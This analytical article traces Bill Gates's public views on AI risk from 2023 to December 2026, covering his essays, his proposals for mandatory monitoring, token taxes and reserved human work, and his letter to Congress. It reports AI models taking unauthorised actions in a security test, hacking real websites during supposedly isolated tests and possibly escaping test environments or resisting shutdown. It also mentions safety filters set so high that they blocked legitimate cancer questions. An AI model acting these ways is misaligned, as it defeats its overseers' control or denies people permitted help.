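Pringle wrote in Fortune that Gates was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity". This misreports his argument, because he called the question profound and set it aside. But he invited the misreading. In his first paragraph he asks what happens if a future AI "wants to get rid of us", and in his second he answers that there is good reason to think people can deal with such concerns, because they have controlled new threats before. He excluded that case from his argument only later. Henshall read him more carefully, citing his signature on the extinction statement as evidence that he might take the long-term risks seriously. Kelly, in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*, wrote for CNN that he sounded less worried than some other executives, which fairly describes his tone.

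The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but Gates devoted only three questions to that risk in his July essay and did not mention that he had signed the statement.

### The Senate forum

On September 13, 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, gathered technology executives, union leaders and civil-society groups for the first of nine closed meetings on AI. Miller put the audience at more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. The appendix to the Senate AI Working Group's later roadmap listed Gates as "Former CEO, Microsoft". It also listed the company's current leaders, Nadella and its president Brad Smith, so Microsoft did not need Gates to speak for it.

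Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and a group discussion followed. Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, while Gates talked about feeding the hungry, according to attendees cited in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer gave the same account of Gates in remarks published by the Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, and used feeding the hungry as an example of innovation that government should support. He also said that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. Gates posted afterwards that government, companies and civil society must work together to "maximise the technology’s benefits and minimise its risks", as quoted in Computer Weekly's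 *US Congress meeting paves way to responsible AI*.

Senators from both parties criticized the format. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, put the participants' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. The meeting produced no commitments from the companies and no draft law.

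Within months of signing the extinction statement, Gates spoke to about two-thirds of the Senate, and by these accounts he talked about hunger. That fits the priorities of both his essays. But the press was shut out and only a phrase or two of what he said is public, so he may have spoken about the dangers of AI as well.

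## From manageable risks to a call for regulation, 2024 to December 2026

In the two years after the Senate forum, Gates added little to what he had argued in 2023. In a January 2024 conversation with Altman, he said that stopping the entire world from doing something dangerous would almost take a "global government", and that countries already found it hard to cooperate on climate and terrorism. Altman thought a global agency for AI was feasible, according to Fox Business' *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*. A month later, *If Bill Gates could ask a time traveler anything* (Royle, 2024) reported that Gates would ask a visitor to the year 2100 whether AI had doomed or helped humanity. In February 2025 he told Jimmy Fallon that AI would leave people unneeded "for most things", though they would reserve some activities, such as baseball, for themselves.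 In 2026 he turned that remark into a policy proposal.

Gates's January 2026 letter was still fairly optimistic, but it warned that a non-government group could use open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon. He called this "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic," as quoted by Fortune (2026). He had been warning about natural pandemics since 2015, and in 2023 he had mentioned AI-assisted bioterrorism only briefly. Pringle (2026) reported that he also expected AI's effect on jobs to grow over the next five years and wanted governments to use 2026 to prepare.

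### The essay of August 2026

On August 26, 2026, Gates published a much darker essay of nearly 6,000 words, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). He called making AI fair and safe for vulnerable people "the world's top priority", ahead of climate change and health crises, Dastin reported for Reuters. That ranking is striking because Gates chairs a foundation that works mainly on health.

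The first of his three main risks is permanent job loss. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and eventually fell as demand and investment recovered. Gates thought AI might not push unemployment that high, but that the lost jobs would not return with the next upturn. In the abridged version of the essay, reposted by a blog as *Guest essay*, he wrote that entry- and mid-level jobs were most at risk, while most new jobs would require skills that take years to learn. He expected sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to suffer early, and robots to compete for some construction and hospitality work by 2030. As evidence that this had begun, he cited a fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues. He called the effect on white-collar jobs modest so far.

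The second risk is that AI gives more power to people who want to do harm. Instructions for bombs, viruses and bioweapons were online long before ChatGPT, but AI makes them easier to find and act on. In 2023 Gates had hoped that defenders with the latest tools would find software flaws before criminals did. Now he wrote that attackers were gaining abilities faster than defenders could fix the weaknesses, and that nobody had managed to separate the harmful uses of these abilities from the harmless ones. He also worried that governments could use autonomous weapons to kill without a human decision and could manipulate public opinion more easily.

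Third, Gates feared that AI companions would replace human relationships, especially for children. As a boy he had few friends and learned to get along with different kinds of people through hard work and his mother's help. He doubted he would have made that effort with a companion that was always available and never got angry.

Gates also wrote in the essay that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. He warned that stronger models might turn against people's interests and that "we could lose control", according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. He had left this possibility out of his main argument in 2023, but now he put it next to crime and cyberattack, under a heading about AI empowering "people (and perhaps AIs)" to do harm. Grouping these risks is sensible, because an AI system that can break into computers for a criminal could also do so in pursuit of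 a goal nobody gave it.

### Why he thinks AI differs from the PC

In July 2023, Gates compared AI's likely effect on jobs to that of the personal computer. By December 2026, he was telling lawmakers that the comparison was "totally misleading" (Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*). He argued that Americans moved from farms to offices over several generations, whereas AI can spread quickly. The new office jobs also needed human thinking, which AI can replace, so someone who loses one kind of mental work may find that AI already does the next. He told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was a very high chance of a net negative outcome.

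Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a rival view of the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), though they did not write it as a reply to Gates. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly, only as fast as people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones.

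The example that impressed Gates most in 2026 was programming, where a computer can check much of the work by running it. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, AI's skill at programming is weak evidence of how soon it will replace a manager or a nurse. Gates conceded in September that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. The fall in employment among young workers is some evidence for his view, but it does not show how far or how fast the losses will spread. Gates answered that governments that waited for larger losses would act too late to help. The three also want institutional reform, so they disagree with Gates more about how urgent it is than about whether to do it.

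### What changed his mind

Gates says technology has stunned him three times: in 1980, at the 2022 demonstration, and in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Programming is the subject he knows best, but in the New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, he called such tools "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

He was also alarmed that the industry had ignored its own warning signs. He told GeekWire that people in AI had said for years that they would stop and think when AI made bioweapons or cyberattacks easier, made people emotionally dependent, eliminated many jobs, or escaped control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. In September he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that AI had crossed the cyber and biological thresholds early in the year. For the cyber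 threshold, he cited models that found bugs in code people had been checking for more than twenty years. For the biological one, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The most dangerous thing'*, he said small groups could now design a new pathogen, which once took a nation state.

The biological claim is harder to assess. Gates told Klein that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today", and two days earlier, on *Meet the Press*, he had spoken of events that cause a billion deaths. But after designing a pathogen, a small group would still have to make it, keep it stable and spread it. His figures are best read as describing how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is.

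Gates exaggerated when he said in August that companies were "full speed ahead". Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in April because the model could launch cyberattacks. In September Anthropic temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a security test, and OpenAI paused training for the second time in less than three months. But these steps, all described in *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), were voluntary and temporary, and Gates was complaining that nothing obliged a company to stop. He said most people in the industry told him they might slow down if everyone else did.

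He also claimed that AI executives were "very worried" in private but kept quiet because they were trying to raise "the next trillion dollars". The claim deserves some weight because he has unusual access to them, but nobody outside those conversations can check it.

The last change concerned loss of control. Gates told GeekWire that he used to expect it "many years from now" but was no longer convinced it was that far off. He referred to a podcast interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems improve. He had also been shocked by reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during supposedly isolated tests.

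Although Gates now saw loss of control as a nearer danger than he had before, in late September he called misuse the "imminent risk" and loss of control the more long-term one. He said AI could not yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

### Mandatory monitoring

Gates wants controls to become mandatory once a model's abilities pass set danger thresholds. The US government already had a voluntary scheme under an executive order of June 2026, which asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release but rules out turning this into a licensing requirement. In the GeekWire interview, Gates asked what threshold the tests were meant to detect and what would happen to a model that crossed it. He had the same objection to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a testing body like FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. Gates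 did not mind using FINRA as a model, but called it "a silly conversation" to have before anyone had settled the criteria.

Gates's example of a threshold is the ability to design new molecules, which someone could use to engineer a disease. Any model with this ability, free or commercial, would need monitoring, and it would be illegal to copy the model elsewhere to remove the monitoring. Developers would have to build in safeguards and keep records that let authorities see how people use the model. Gates thought a kill switch alone would not prevent an attack, because someone would first have to notice that a user was planning one.

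Klein asked Gates about the argument that self-interest and the fear of product-liability lawsuits will make companies careful enough. Klein attributed this argument to President Trump, the adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits, and called relying on the industry to regulate itself "just insane". His answer is strong where the harm could be enormous, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and can take no more than the company is worth. The threat of one therefore does little to discourage a company from risking millions of deaths.

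Gates was too optimistic when he told Reuters that countries could monitor molecule design without hindering the industry's development. He complained to Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its models, Mythos and Fable, too high, so that people asking about cancer ended up with smaller models. Drug designers and bioterrorists may ask similar questions, and a mandatory system would have to tell them apart, as Anthropic's filters must.

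### Hosted platforms for open models

Monitoring is hardest to enforce on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone with a copy can switch off the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Gates therefore wants open models above the threshold to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. Users would send requests to the platform and could adapt the model, but could not download its parameters.

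Defenders of open models value being able to run them privately, study their internals and change them without a company's permission. Gates partly answers them by saying the models could stay free and customisable. But users would lose privacy and independence from the host, and researchers could inspect only what the platform allowed. Whether that is worth it depends mainly on where the threshold is set. The trade-off seems reasonable for a model that can help design a pathogen, but bad for one that cannot. The rule also could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

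### New institutions

Gates called for national bodies that could set AI priorities across security, employment, education, taxation and health, and for an international organisation. He wanted the international organisation to borrow from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Nuclear inspectors check what countries are doing, aviation has common safety standards that national authorities apply, and the ozone treaties restrict trade with countries that stay outside them.

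Gates had raised the obvious objection himself in 2023, when he asked whether every country would agree to a pause. He now told Reuters that China might restrict dangerous releases if the United States moved first, and that then "the whole world would go along with that", which is a hopeful guess. His staff were trying to arrange a meeting with President Xi Jinping, tentatively for November. That month Ginzburg (2026) reported on the Israeli site ynet that Gates blamed the Trump administration for holding up international efforts against AI-assisted bioweapons.

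In the essay he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but did not expect one. He still does not support a global pause, but he now doubts only whether a slowdown is possible. In 2023 he had also asked "why to stop".

CTV News expected pushback from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. That complaint is about tone and doesn't address any of Gates's proposals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni was more sympathetic, judging by the headline of his response as listed by GeekWire: "Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription".

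### The token tax

An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages, but a company that buys a robot can usually deduct the whole cost at once. Gates argued that this encourages employers to choose machines over workers. He had first proposed a robot tax nine years earlier and now also proposed a token tax on the units of computation AI systems use. The money would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

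Employers can deduct wages too, so a robot's tax advantage comes mainly from avoiding payroll tax, which adds 7.65% to the cost of most wages. In his essay, Gates mentions a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53. Taxing the robot at the same rate would raise its cost to only $10.77, and it would take a tax of about 115% to make the two cost the same. A modest tax would therefore save few jobs where the gap is that wide, though it could change the decision where costs are closer and would still raise money. Gates claimed only that it would slow the move away from human labour "a little".

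Critics say such a tax is economically inefficient. Gates agrees, but says they ignore the wider value of work and that faster innovation will make a little inefficiency affordable. His condition that the tax should spare beneficial uses, such as cheaper medicine and education, poses a harder problem, because a hospital might use the same AI service to improve diagnoses and to replace its receptionists, and the tax office would have to separate the two uses.

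### Human Reserved work

Gates used the term "Human Reserved" for work that society would keep for people even if machines could do it. He compared it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. Some work would be reserved for economic reasons, since he did not think a 55-year-old construction worker could simply move to elder care and find it fulfilling. Other work would be reserved because it is personal, such as a doctor telling a patient that they have an incurable disease. The caregivers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's helped inspire the idea.

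The boundary could shift, with AI entering some occupations over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and use the technology. Gates told Reuters that society should reserve up to 40% of current jobs for people. He had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work through ways of reaching that share, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

He raised the main difficulties himself: who decides what to reserve, and how to stop companies from using robots anyway. He had no settled answer and wrote that these questions "will need to be worked out in public". Customers would also pay more for reserved services. Higher prices may be acceptable for bedside care but are harder to justify across 40% of jobs.

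### The letter to Congress

On December 3, 2026, Gates told an Axios conference that he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). He hoped such incidents would make the country "wake up". The next day he published an open letter to the incoming Congress, with seven steps for its first 100 days. In the order given by Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, they are:

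1. Lawmakers and their staff should use AI in their own work.
2. Congress should fund trials of AI in public services and keep human help available.
3. A single office in the executive branch should direct AI policy across agencies.
4. The government should track job losses better, start retraining now and change taxes to favour employment.
5. Developers should share safety evaluations before release and report incidents, and regulators should have powers to act.
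6. Federal standards, including age checks, should cover AI companions used by minors.
7. The country should strengthen its cyber and biological defences and build an AI-based early warning system.

The fifth step contains most of what Gates had been asking for since August, and would replace a voluntary scheme with a legal duty. Companies would have to give the government their safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models. They could not release sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards, and federal regulators could enforce these limits, according to Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. Much would depend on how Congress defined "sufficiently powerful". Gates had complained that the threshold in the voluntary scheme was unclear.

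Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, writes that developers would have to report serious incidents under the plan. These reports would complement the evaluations, because tests before release can catch only problems that someone thought to test for. Aviation regulators similarly use accident reports to correct rules that failed. The reports would help with catastrophic risks only if they also covered near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

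Gates endorsed recent proposals for AI restrictions by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by Altman and Brockman of OpenAI. In August he had written that he had always wanted faster innovation but that with AI his feelings were "more complicated". In December he sharpened this, calling them "different".

### Financial ties and the "flawed messenger"

Gates told Reuters that his foundation was working with Anthropic on AI-powered health checks for pregnancy and with OpenAI on help for health workers in Rwanda. He also planned to speak about charitable giving to staff at both companies, which were preparing to go public. He therefore had reasons to stay on good terms with two of the companies he wanted regulated.

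Gates conceded to The New York Times that his vast wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly during his time in charge. He thought his position also had advantages, because he knew the industry and no longer had to worry about a company's profits. He said that "Innovation lover is scared" was perhaps a more poignant message coming from him. He avoided criticising any company by name, including Microsoft, which was among those racing to sell businesses AI that could replace their workers.

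His proposals would both help and hurt the companies he has ties to. Limits on open-weight models would protect firms that sell access to closed ones, including OpenAI and Microsoft, while a token tax and mandatory monitoring would raise those firms' costs.
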